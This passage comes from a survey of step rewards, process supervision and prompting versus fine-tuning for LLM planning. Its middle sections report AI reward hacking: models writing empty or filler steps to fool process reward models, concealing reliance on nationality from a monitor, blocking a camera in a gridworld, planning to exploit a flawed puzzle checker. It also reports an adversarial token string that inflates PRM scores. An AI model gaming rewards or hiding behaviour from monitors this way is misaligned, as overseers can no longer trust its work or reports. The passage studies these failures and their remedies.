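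A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight during training. Trainers set a limit $\varepsilon$ on the amount of violation $v$, and after each step they update the weight $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(v-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\eta$ controls how fast it moves. Suppose the limit on the probability of illegal moves is 0.05, $\eta=1$ and $\lambda$ starts at 0. If that probability is 0.4, the weight rises to 0.35. If it then falls to 0.2, the weight still rises, to 0.5, because the model is still over the limit. Once the probability reaches 0.02, the weight starts to fall. The limit has to be above zero, because a language model never gives an illegal move a probability of exactly zero and the weight would otherwise keep growing.

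*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) compares the two approaches on a task with a target of 70%. Every fixed weight it tried either left the constraint violated or overshot the target and reduced accuracy, while the multiplier reached the target for a wide range of $\eta$. *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar advantage in repairing damaged images, where large fixed penalties interfered with the main objective. Neither paper tests the reasoning steps of a language model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of network.

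### Soft terms and hard layers

The alternative to a soft term is a hard constraint built into the network. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) calls this a differentiable reasoning layer.

One such layer, the semantic probabilistic layer, acts as a mask on whole outputs. It removes the invalid ones and divides the probabilities of the rest by their total $Z$, which is 0.6 in the Blocksworld example. The semantic loss is $-\log Z$, which leads to a neat comparison. If the correct move is "put down C", the loss with the hard layer is

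$$-\log\frac{0.4}{0.6}=-\log 0.4+\log 0.6\approx0.92-0.51=0.41.$$

The soft method adds the semantic loss to the imitation loss, while the hard layer in effect subtracts it. The hard layer therefore removes the training pressure on the underlying network to avoid illegal moves. This fits Huang and Ontañón's finding that agents trained with a mask made many invalid choices once the mask was removed.

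*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 18 classification tasks. It trained small predictors rather than language models, with a fixed weight of 1 for the soft term. The table shows some of the results with rules supplied by experts. It omits the hard layer's consistency because that layer always obeyed the rules.

| Task | Consistent, no rule | Consistent, soft | F1, no rule | F1, soft | F1, hard |
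|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Sushi preferences | 6% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Road scenes | 65% | 81% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Warcraft paths | 86% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 63% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The soft term made predictions more consistent wherever there was much room for improvement, but seldom more accurate. The clearest gain in F1 was on Sudoku, where the rules tightly restrict the answer, but even that gain is uncertain because scores varied by about 0.1 between training runs without the rule. More than three quarters of the Sudoku predictions still broke a rule. The hard layer was more accurate on some tasks and less accurate on others, but it also used a different output network, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference.

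The study mainly tested whether language models can write the rules. They usually produced correct formulas from detailed descriptions, and these worked about as well as the experts' rules. Only one formula made predictions less consistent when used with the soft term. It was written by an 8-billion-parameter model for a task about visual patterns and allowed just 2% of the valid answers, and consistency fell from 66% to 42%. Overly permissive rules did little harm to consistency.

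A small calculation shows why an overly strict rule is so damaging. Suppose someone wrongly forbids "put down C", although the training plans require it. If $p$ is the probability of that move and every other move is allowed, the total loss is

$$-\log p-w\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=1/(1+w)$. With a weight of 1, the model makes the correct move only half the time. It then follows neither the examples nor the rule reliably.

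With less detailed descriptions, only about half of the usable formulas were correct, and many of the others reduced consistency, in one case from 91% to 2%. With a soft term, the training examples can at least limit the effect of a bad rule. On the road scenes, one faulty formula reduced consistency with the true rules from 65% to 38% as a soft term and to zero as a hard layer.

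## How models exploit step rewards, and whether such rewards make training safer

When the scoring rule doesn't match the designers' aim, a model can earn a high reward in an unintended way, which is called reward hacking. Step rewards give the model a way to do this that outcome rewards don't, because the model decides how many steps to write.

### Repeating steps that earn credit

Suppose every valid step in Blocksworld earns +1 and a plan's score is the sum of its steps' rewards. Plan P1 puts A on B in four steps, so it scores 4. Before moving A, the model could also pick up B and put it down again. These two moves change nothing overall, but both are valid, so the score rises to 6. Every further pair of such moves adds another 2. In a group of these two plans, the direct one has an advantage of −1 and the padded one +1, so training makes the better solution less likely. A bonus for reaching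 the goal would not help, since both plans earn it.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model exploited a learned process reward model (PRM). They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, adding the PRM's score for each step to a reward of 5 for a correct answer. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contained no mathematics but scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but the whole solution had a return of about 146, far more than the reward of 5 for a correct answer.

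| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Answers and raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Answers and normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Answers and normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Answers and step scores with both remedies below | 31.4% |

The first remedy, Clip, replaces each score $r$ with $\min(r-\eta,\,0)$, so good steps get zero reward and bad steps get a negative one. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The intermediate scores then cancel, much as in potential-based shaping, so the return from any step before the last equals that step's score. If every valid step scores 1, Delta gives P1 a total of 1 with or without the detour. Together the remedies prevent the damage, but they beat answer rewards alone by less than a point.

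Limiting the total reward can remove the incentive to pad. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audits a model that earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, with nothing extra for a fourth. The model wrote 6.1 lines on average, and 63% of the lines in correct solutions contained arithmetic, compared with 51% in incorrect ones, which is not what simple padding would look like. The milestone reward that Clay and colleagues used successfully was also limited, because the problem had only five milestones.

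### Scoring a trace by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing itself. Their method, PURE, values a trace by its worst remaining step. If step $w$ has the lowest score of all $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

P1 now scores 1 whether it has four steps or six. For P4, suppose a PRM scores the three steps 0.9, −0.8 and −0.3. Summing gives returns of −0.2, −1.1 and −0.3, while PURE gives −0.8, −0.8 and 0. The legal first step gets the same penalty as the illegal second step because it led there. PURE loses precision here in exchange for stability.

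The researchers trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen from the starting model's 39.5% to about 30%. The PRM scored opening remarks about how to approach a problem more highly than flawed attempts to solve it, so the model learned to write about problems without solving them. The worst-step rule avoided this collapse. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

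| Reward under PURE | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer checks only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training with the PRM also matched the accuracy of answer checks alone in about 30% as many steps. But nearly all of the mixed reward's lead, with its average of 53.3%, comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it reached 82.5% and the other two rewards reached 60.0%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the mixed reward averaged 46.0%, and the other two averaged 45.4% and 45.3%. The gains of the other two models are spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

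The PRM-only figures also overstate how well the method works, because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Every PRM-only run ended in reward hacking. In the plotted run, it began at step 270, when the PRM's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. Without answer checks, the researchers could not have known which checkpoint to keep.

In these late failures the model wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. A PRM of this kind reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless sentence can't reflect whether a solution follows. Using the minimum step score also discourages the model from writing more, since another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the same weakness in another PRM when responses were scored by their worst step. Within 100 training steps their model had a perfect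 score and an accuracy of zero, because it answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This resembles the inaction trap, except that here the empty answer gets a perfect score. In Cheng and colleagues' main experiment, checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this kind of failure.

Models can also change how they divide their answers into steps. In another version of PURE, the baseline penalised answers with many steps, and the model learned to put its whole answer into one very long step. *ExpRL* (2026) divides solutions at their headings. After training with process rewards and a length penalty, many solutions had one heading or none, which left the PRM little to score separately. A run without the length penalty kept a wider range of heading counts, although it used a different version of the model.

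Models can also exploit answer checks. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, the checker began to accept some long, repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Using a repetition detector to mark such solutions as wrong did not help much, because the model produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

### True but empty steps

Models can exploit a reward for well-supported sentences by writing ones that don't help answer the question. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, while training small models to answer questions about a supplied text. Their method, FaithRL, gives each sentence of reasoning +1 if a PRM finds support for it in the text and −1 otherwise.

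FaithRL therefore includes an information-gain penalty. It compares each sentence that the PRM approves with the earlier sentence closest to it in meaning. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the new sentence's reward drops from 1 to 0.8 for the first restatement of that earlier sentence, 0.6 for the second, and so on down to 0. The penalty depends only on similarity, so a model that cited a different irrelevant fact each time would avoid it.

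Its effect was small. The next table shows how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B performed when the researchers removed one part of FaithRL at a time. Faithfulness is the share of answers that a language model judged to be supported by the text, and accuracy is an F1 score for overlap with the correct answer.

| Version | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Without the information-gain penalty | 77.9 | 61.1 |
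| Without a penalty on repeated phrases | 74.1 | 54.7 |
| Without resampling | 67.2 | 54.3 |

Resampling is the most valuable part. It cuts the reasoning off before the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there. Training can then compare two continuations of the same sound reasoning.

FaithRL also has an outcome override. If the final answer is wrong, every token of the reasoning gets −1, regardless of how the PRM scored the individual sentences. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes a similar rule in Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing programs, where the reward for reasoning depends on how the code runs. An override stops a model from earning reward for legal moves that don't reach the goal. But in Blocksworld it would treat P3 the same as P2 and P4, as a plain outcome reward does. It also wouldn't penalise the padded version of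 P1, because that version reaches the goal.

### Writing for the PRM

A learned PRM may also respond to how a step is worded. Tiwari and colleagues tested two open PRMs by altering ProcessBench solutions or their questions and measuring how much the scores changed on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
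| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording rightly had little effect on either PRM's scores, but a false assumption hardly changed the Skywork model's scores, and removing the question had little effect on either model's. The paper's discussion says Skywork detects unrelated questions better than Qwen, but these averages contradict that. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM was much easier to fool. An optimised string of 100 tokens, mostly connectives such as "Therefore", raised its average score on eight unseen faulty solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The same attack had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter version and none on the Qwen model.

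Models can also learn to exploit a PRM during ordinary training, without an attacker. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems, with the small Skywork PRM as the only source of reward. The PRM's score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The problems are far too hard for a model of this size, so low accuracy alone is weak evidence of exploitation. In a more informative test, the trained model's solutions to new problems scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 before training. After another model reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, they scored 0.472. Style therefore accounted for $0.169/0.395\approx 43\%$ of the gain. The other 57% survived rewording, but this doesn't show that it came from good reasoning.

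One response is to add penalties as exploits appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that write counselling replies or short stories, using a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward seems to encourage. It can add one new penalty at a time. A judge then applies all current penalties to every output, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each violation. The system retires any penalty that the sampled outputs no longer trigger.

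Without these penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Similar habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. With the penalties, the final score was 3.80 instead of 3.37 on an independent counselling benchmark, and 60.5 instead of 54.8 on a writing benchmark. The method scores whole responses, so it is untested for step rewards. The idea should work there too, but it can only catch habits that the language model recognises as bad.

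### The safety case for judging steps

Researchers could patch these exploits because they noticed them, but the safety argument for process supervision is about strategies that nobody notices. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that optimising for a measured result rewards anything that raises the measurement, including misleading whoever does the measuring. If people instead reward steps that they understand and find sensible, a harmful strategy is rewarded only when its steps look sensible too. Stuhlmüller and Byun also pointed out that people can assess the reasoning behind a long-range forecast or a policy now, while its results may arrive too late to train on.

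In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome reward may reinforce a bad process that happens to end well. OpenAI also suggested that process supervision might provide this safety benefit without reducing performance, at least in mathematics. For training, this claim was only a reasonable hope, because Lightman and colleagues had tested step scores only for selecting solutions.

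Some later evidence supports the worry about outcome rewards. Nie and colleagues collected correct answers that rested on unsupported claims and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about those claims. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of the new questions. This is a worst-case rate, because they kept the most damaging of five questions each time, but it shows that a bad step behind a correct answer can lead to unfaithful answers later. On this set, 53% of answers were faithful after training on outcomes alone and 66% after FaithRL. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that answer rewards also teach models to guess and verify, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a derivation and giving up earns none. It recommends penalising the process but does not test this in training.

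The safety argument applies only if each step is scored by judging the step itself. Rollout labels, progress rewards and PRIME all base their step scores on final results, so they would reward a harmful step that made success more likely. Much of what researchers call process supervision therefore lacks the safety benefit that Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind.

Training a model on approval may hold it back. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An evaluator who rewarded only sensible-looking moves would probably have trained it away. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) concede the point for Go, where the rules define winning perfectly. They argue that where the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or an exploit, and people may be unable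 to tell which. Approval also need not limit a model to what its overseer could do, since recognising a good plan is easier than devising one.

The other objection is that evaluators miss problems. The PRMs above approved empty and faulty steps, and human evaluators get tired or lack expertise. Harm can also come from a combination of steps that each look fine. MONA is an attempt to prevent such combinations without having to detect them.

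### MONA: approval in place of later results

MONA, from Google DeepMind, stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards of all later steps as well as its own. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's forecast, so that action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ earns

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. An action that sets up a later exploit gets no extra reward when the exploit succeeds.

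In Blocksworld, the reward for "unstack C from A" would depend on what the overseer expected of it, not on later moves, so adding a detour would no longer increase the credit for earlier steps. But an overseer who approved of every legal move would still reinforce picking up B, because that mistake takes only one step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, each designed to contain an exploit that takes several steps. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Ordinary reinforcement learning led Gemini to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but did not pass the code's score back to the test-writing step. Over ten training runs per method, MONA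 earned less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning but did better on hidden, high-quality tests.

In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. Changing only the nationality in an application also changed its decisions. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as the permitted information allows, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. Training pressure on written reasoning can make that reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing.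 But the monitor may not have been the cause here, because the outcome was much the same in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

The third was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole, and the episode ended once the camera saw this happen. An agent trained to look many moves ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. A myopic agent with good forecasts pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed, but at some planning horizons it still performed well without using the exploit.

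In another experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result. A frozen copy of the model finished the task, and its decision determined the approval. Nationality began to influence decisions again, even though the training was still myopic, because the model had learned to use its first step to influence the frozen copy. To prevent this, approval has to depend on whether a step seems wise in advance, which rules out rollouts, the easiest way to produce step labels.

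These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, but the two with language models had only two steps each, and the exploits were there by design. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. It could also try to make a poor step look good to the overseer, since approval remains part of its reward. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring instead. In the more capable systems, each step would have to be small enough for the overseer to judge and for any harm within it to be tolerable, but how small that is remains uncertain.

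## Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Step-level training requires labels and computing power, and it can go wrong in the ways described above, while a prompt takes a few minutes to write. The arguments for training are that nobody has to restate the rules, compliance does not depend on their wording, errors are corrected in the parameters themselves, and each use costs less. PDDL-INSTRUCT's rise from 28% to 94% on Blocksworld does not show that training works better than prompting, because it compares the trained Llama-3-8B with the untrained model, rather than with the untrained model given the best possible prompt.

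### Four claims about training

Not having to restate the rules in every prompt is a small advantage of fine-tuning. PlanBench, a widely used planning benchmark, explains the actions and restrictions of Blocksworld in about 260 words, which a program can paste into every request. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) warn in *RLPE* that the puzzles are close to impossible without some version of the rules. Training doesn't always remove the rules from the input, since the examples in PDDL-INSTRUCT's first phase included them.

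The evidence on wording is mixed. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial languages to 18 open models, either by fine-tuning them on sample strings or by putting the same strings in the prompt. They tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one error. When they changed the alphabet but kept the grammar, Qwen2.5-7B's performance hardly changed with fine-tuning but varied much more with prompting, where it was worst for tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining.

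Prompted models also depend on names when planning. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) changed only the names of Blocksworld's predicates, such as "clear", and a prompted model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Fine-tuned planners depend on names too. PDDL-INSTRUCT showed a similar gap, scoring 30 percentage points lower on Mystery Blocksworld than on Blocksworld.

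The claim about correcting errors in the parameters has better support. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B five kinds of instruction, either only when they tested it or throughout reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks and average response length in tokens on four of them, excluding the coding test.

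| Instruction | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained | Length, prompted | Length, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason first | 39.3% | 47.0% | 1,305 | 1,039 |
| Plan first | 37.9% | 45.6% | 846 | 962 |
| Write code | 37.5% | 46.6% | 691 | 919 |
| Recall knowledge | 40.2% | 44.0% | 990 | 1,078 |
| Use examples (none supplied) | 26.1% | 47.6% | 1,219 | 774 |

The untrained model scored 40.6% with no instruction, so every instruction made it slightly worse until training taught it to use that instruction. The 26.1% includes a zero on the coding test, where the model wrote no code that would run. The reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so this is evidence for fine-tuning in general rather than for rewarding or penalising individual steps.

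Fine-tuning can also make a model perform worse. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL files. Among the files that a program could parse, the share that a planner could solve rose from 9.7% to 80.1% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 37.5% to 29.7% for GPT-OSS-20B.

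Fine-tuning can raise or lower the cost of each request. If training costs $500 and removes 350 tokens of rules from each request, at $1 per million tokens, it takes about 1.4 million requests to recover the cost. The model's own working usually costs far more than the rules, and in the table above, training shortened it for two instructions and lengthened it for three. The larger savings come from replacing a big model with a small one or from avoiding repeated attempts.

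### The 8-puzzle study

Schepanowski and Ling found in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (November 2025) that repeated attempts can be very expensive. Four models attempted the same 50 instances of the 8-puzzle without writing or running code. The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the tiles in order.

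Each model attempted the puzzles with three prompts. One gave only the rules. Another added three worked examples that repeated the board after every move. The third showed how to solve the same boards with a simple search, guided by how far the tiles were from their places. GPT-5-Thinking did best with the search prompt, solving 30% of the puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 22% with the ordinary worked examples. The search prompt made GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro worse. GPT-5-mini never solved more than 8%, Gemini solved one puzzle and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Gemini and Llama failed mainly because they made invalid moves.

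The researchers then allowed up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when they also told it what had gone wrong and how long the shortest solution was. On average, each solved puzzle took about 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, although 21 would have been enough. Gemini and GPT-5-mini peaked at 18%, and both reached that figure without any feedback, so they benefited mostly from the extra attempts.

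In the last experiment, a program gave the model the current board, a list of all valid moves and its previous move. The model chose one move, the program applied it, and the process repeated up to 50 times. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking went back to an earlier position in every run, Gemini in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit, making about 47 valid moves per puzzle but ending only about six steps closer to the goal.

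Validity was therefore not the only obstacle. As with plan P3, a series of legal moves can still miss the goal.

However, the zeros are weaker evidence of poor planning than they appear. GPT-5-Thinking had solved 15 of these puzzles when it could write out a whole solution. When it chose one move per call, it had to work out a new plan each time and had no record of the positions it had visited before the last one. The study also tested only one type of puzzle and didn't allow tools. It included no fine-tuned model, so it can't show that training would have done better.

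### Newer models on a larger puzzle

Those four models are now out of date. In October 2026, Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested seven newer ones on four-by-four boards, some with blocked cells. Each model had to write a complete plan in one response, with no tools or feedback. The main test used 320 boards whose shortest solutions had 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, with three attempts at each. The score for a model is

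$$\mathrm{SPE}=R\times Q\times E,$$

where $R$ is the share of plans with no illegal move, $Q$ is the share of those legal plans that reach the goal, and $E$ is the shortest possible length divided by the actual length, averaged over the successful plans.

| Model | $R$ | $Q$ | $E$ | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.745 |
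| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 0.558 | 0.466 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.541 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 0.629 | 0.377 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.615 | 0.344 |

The top three models completed all 960 plans without an illegal move. They also completed every plan on a harder set with shortest solutions of 50 and 60 moves, though they used 71 to 99 more moves than necessary on average. Rewarding valid steps would therefore have no errors to correct in these models on this task.

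Training models to avoid illegal moves would do little for the weaker models either. Haiku 4.5 wrote 33 illegal plans and 389 legal plans that did not reach the goal. If training removed every illegal move and $Q$ stayed the same, its success rate would rise only from 56% to 58%.

These boards are easier than random ones in one respect. Cheng and Ling chose boards with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place, whereas many sliding puzzles require moving tiles away first. Still, other evidence points to fast progress. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) finds that models released before late 2024 solved almost none of its logic puzzles, and that success rose sharply from about November 2025. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, a strong classical planner, on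 standard benchmarks.

Unfamiliar names remain a problem for some models. On Mystery Blocksworld, Jiang and colleagues measured success rates of 6.2% for GPT-5.2, 60.5% for Claude 4.6 and 82.0% for GLM-5 when each wrote its plans directly. The 2025 failures are no longer good evidence that prompting cannot produce valid moves, but prompting does not yet produce them reliably for every model and vocabulary.

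### Worked examples and learned prompts

Much of the earlier pessimism about prompting came from tests of prompts with worked examples. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 261 Blocksworld problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. GPT-4 solved 3.8% without examples and 59.3% with examples of this exact kind of problem. It solved 51.3% with more general examples, which took all towers apart and rebuilt them. Accuracy fell as the towers grew taller than the two or three blocks in the examples.

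Another of their prompts annotated each action with the state before it, the reason the action was applicable and the state after it. This is close to the format PDDL-INSTRUCT trains on, yet GPT-4 solved only 6.9% of the problems with it. The two studies used different models and problems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model may need training on this format to benefit from it.

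Stechly and colleagues also tested whether such failures came from mistakes in individual calculations. Five models correctly answered all 118 possible single-digit calculations in an arithmetic task, but worked examples did not reliably help GPT-4-Turbo chain many of these calculations together. The errors therefore arose in carrying out the procedure rather than in the individual calculations. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) similarly reports that models copied the style of worked examples in a number puzzle without finding the solution.

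Singhal and colleagues train a model to write the prompt. This advisor, which has 9 billion parameters, reads ten attempts by another model, gpt-oss-20b, and writes one prompt for all further questions. They train the advisor with GRPO, rewarding it according to how many of the ten questions gpt-oss-20b answers correctly with that prompt. The parameters of gpt-oss-20b do not change.

The test on PlanBench used Blocksworld problems and counted only the shortest possible plans as correct. With the benchmark's own prompt, which includes the rules and an example, gpt-oss-20b solved about 5%. Prompts from the untrained advisor raised this to 22%, and prompts from the trained one to 47%. Prompts from Claude Opus 5, which had no special training, raised it to 58%. If a better prompt can add more than 50 points, comparing a fine-tuned model with one given a plain prompt may partly measure how poor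 the prompt was.

Learned prompts also have drawbacks. Training an advisor took 9 to 14 hours on five B200 chips, and advisors did not always help models they weren't trained with. On a different set of logic puzzles, an advisor trained with gpt-oss-20b improved the larger gpt-oss-120b by 12.3 points, but on average it made three other models slightly worse.

Prompt writers can exploit loosely stated tasks, much as models exploit loosely stated rewards. Another version of the PlanBench task accepted valid plans of any length. In many of their prompts, the frontier models told gpt-oss-20b to put every block on the table and rebuild from there. Their scores were 20 to 23 points lower on the version that required the shortest plans, while the trained advisor's score was 16 points lower.

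### What prompting does better

Ordinary prompting requires no training run, and a change to the rules takes effect at once. For example, a new rule that nothing may stand on block C can be added to a prompt in one sentence. Fine-tuning a model to follow the rule takes new examples and another round of training, and the model may still produce moves that were legal under the old rules.

Models can also use some information more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they are fine-tuned on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared prompting and fine-tuning using facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash could not have seen before. One set described fictional celebrities, for example as the director of an invented film. When fine-tuned on sentences that put the name before the description, the model almost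 never picked the right name from the description, but it was right nearly every time with the same sentences in its prompt. Prompting also did better on simple logical inferences. Fine-tuning matched, and sometimes outperformed, prompting when the researchers had a model write out inferences from the facts and added them to the training data.

In a smaller experiment that is closer to learning valid steps, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming formulas, in which, for instance, $b^x$ becomes $x^b$. Prompting worked better than fine-tuning with few examples, but adding more hardly changed its results, while fine-tuning kept improving.

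That pattern helps reconcile these findings with those of Ghosh and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models were usually better than prompted ones at recognising new strings from the language they had learned, especially with many examples. When the researchers changed the grammar, fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods worked well only on the language closest to the original. Neither study trained models on judgements of individual reasoning steps, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to that kind of training.

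### Checking at run time

Neither training nor prompting guarantees that the next step is valid, and small error rates add up. If each step is invalid with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a plan of $L$ steps has no invalid step with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^L,$$

as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) sets out. With an error rate of 5%, a ten-step plan is clean 60% of the time. Training that cut the rate to 1% would raise this to 90%, but a plan of 39 steps would still contain an error about a third of the time. (Real errors tend to cluster in the same plans, which leaves more of the others clean.)

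A checker at run time can rule out invalid steps. Constrained decoding masks forbidden options as the model writes, while a validator such as VAL can check the finished plan and return it to the model with an error message if it is invalid. If 68% of a model's plans are valid and its attempts are independent, three attempts produce at least one valid plan 97% of the time, and the validator never accepts an invalid one.

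The model can also leave the planning to a classical planner and only describe the problem in PDDL. Jiang and colleagues combined their fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with such a planner and let the model repair its PDDL files when the tools reported errors. The system solved 78.0% of Logistics tasks and 87.3% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks. The best of six larger models that wrote plans directly reached 56.8% and 82.0%. Most of the system's success came from the planner and the fine-tuning. Repairs added 0.6 to 3.7 points for the three models that training had improved, and 7.9 points for GPT-OSS-20B, which training had made worse. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that a similar system was no better than GPT-5-mini alone on easy and medium Blocksworld problems, but 7 points better on hard ones.

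The guarantee covers only the rules written into the checker. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a program for the 15-puzzle accepted swaps between two numbered tiles, which the real puzzle forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified this flaw and planned to use it to solve the puzzle faster. Similarly, if the model describes the starting position wrongly, a planner will find a valid plan for the wrong problem.

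### When each one makes sense

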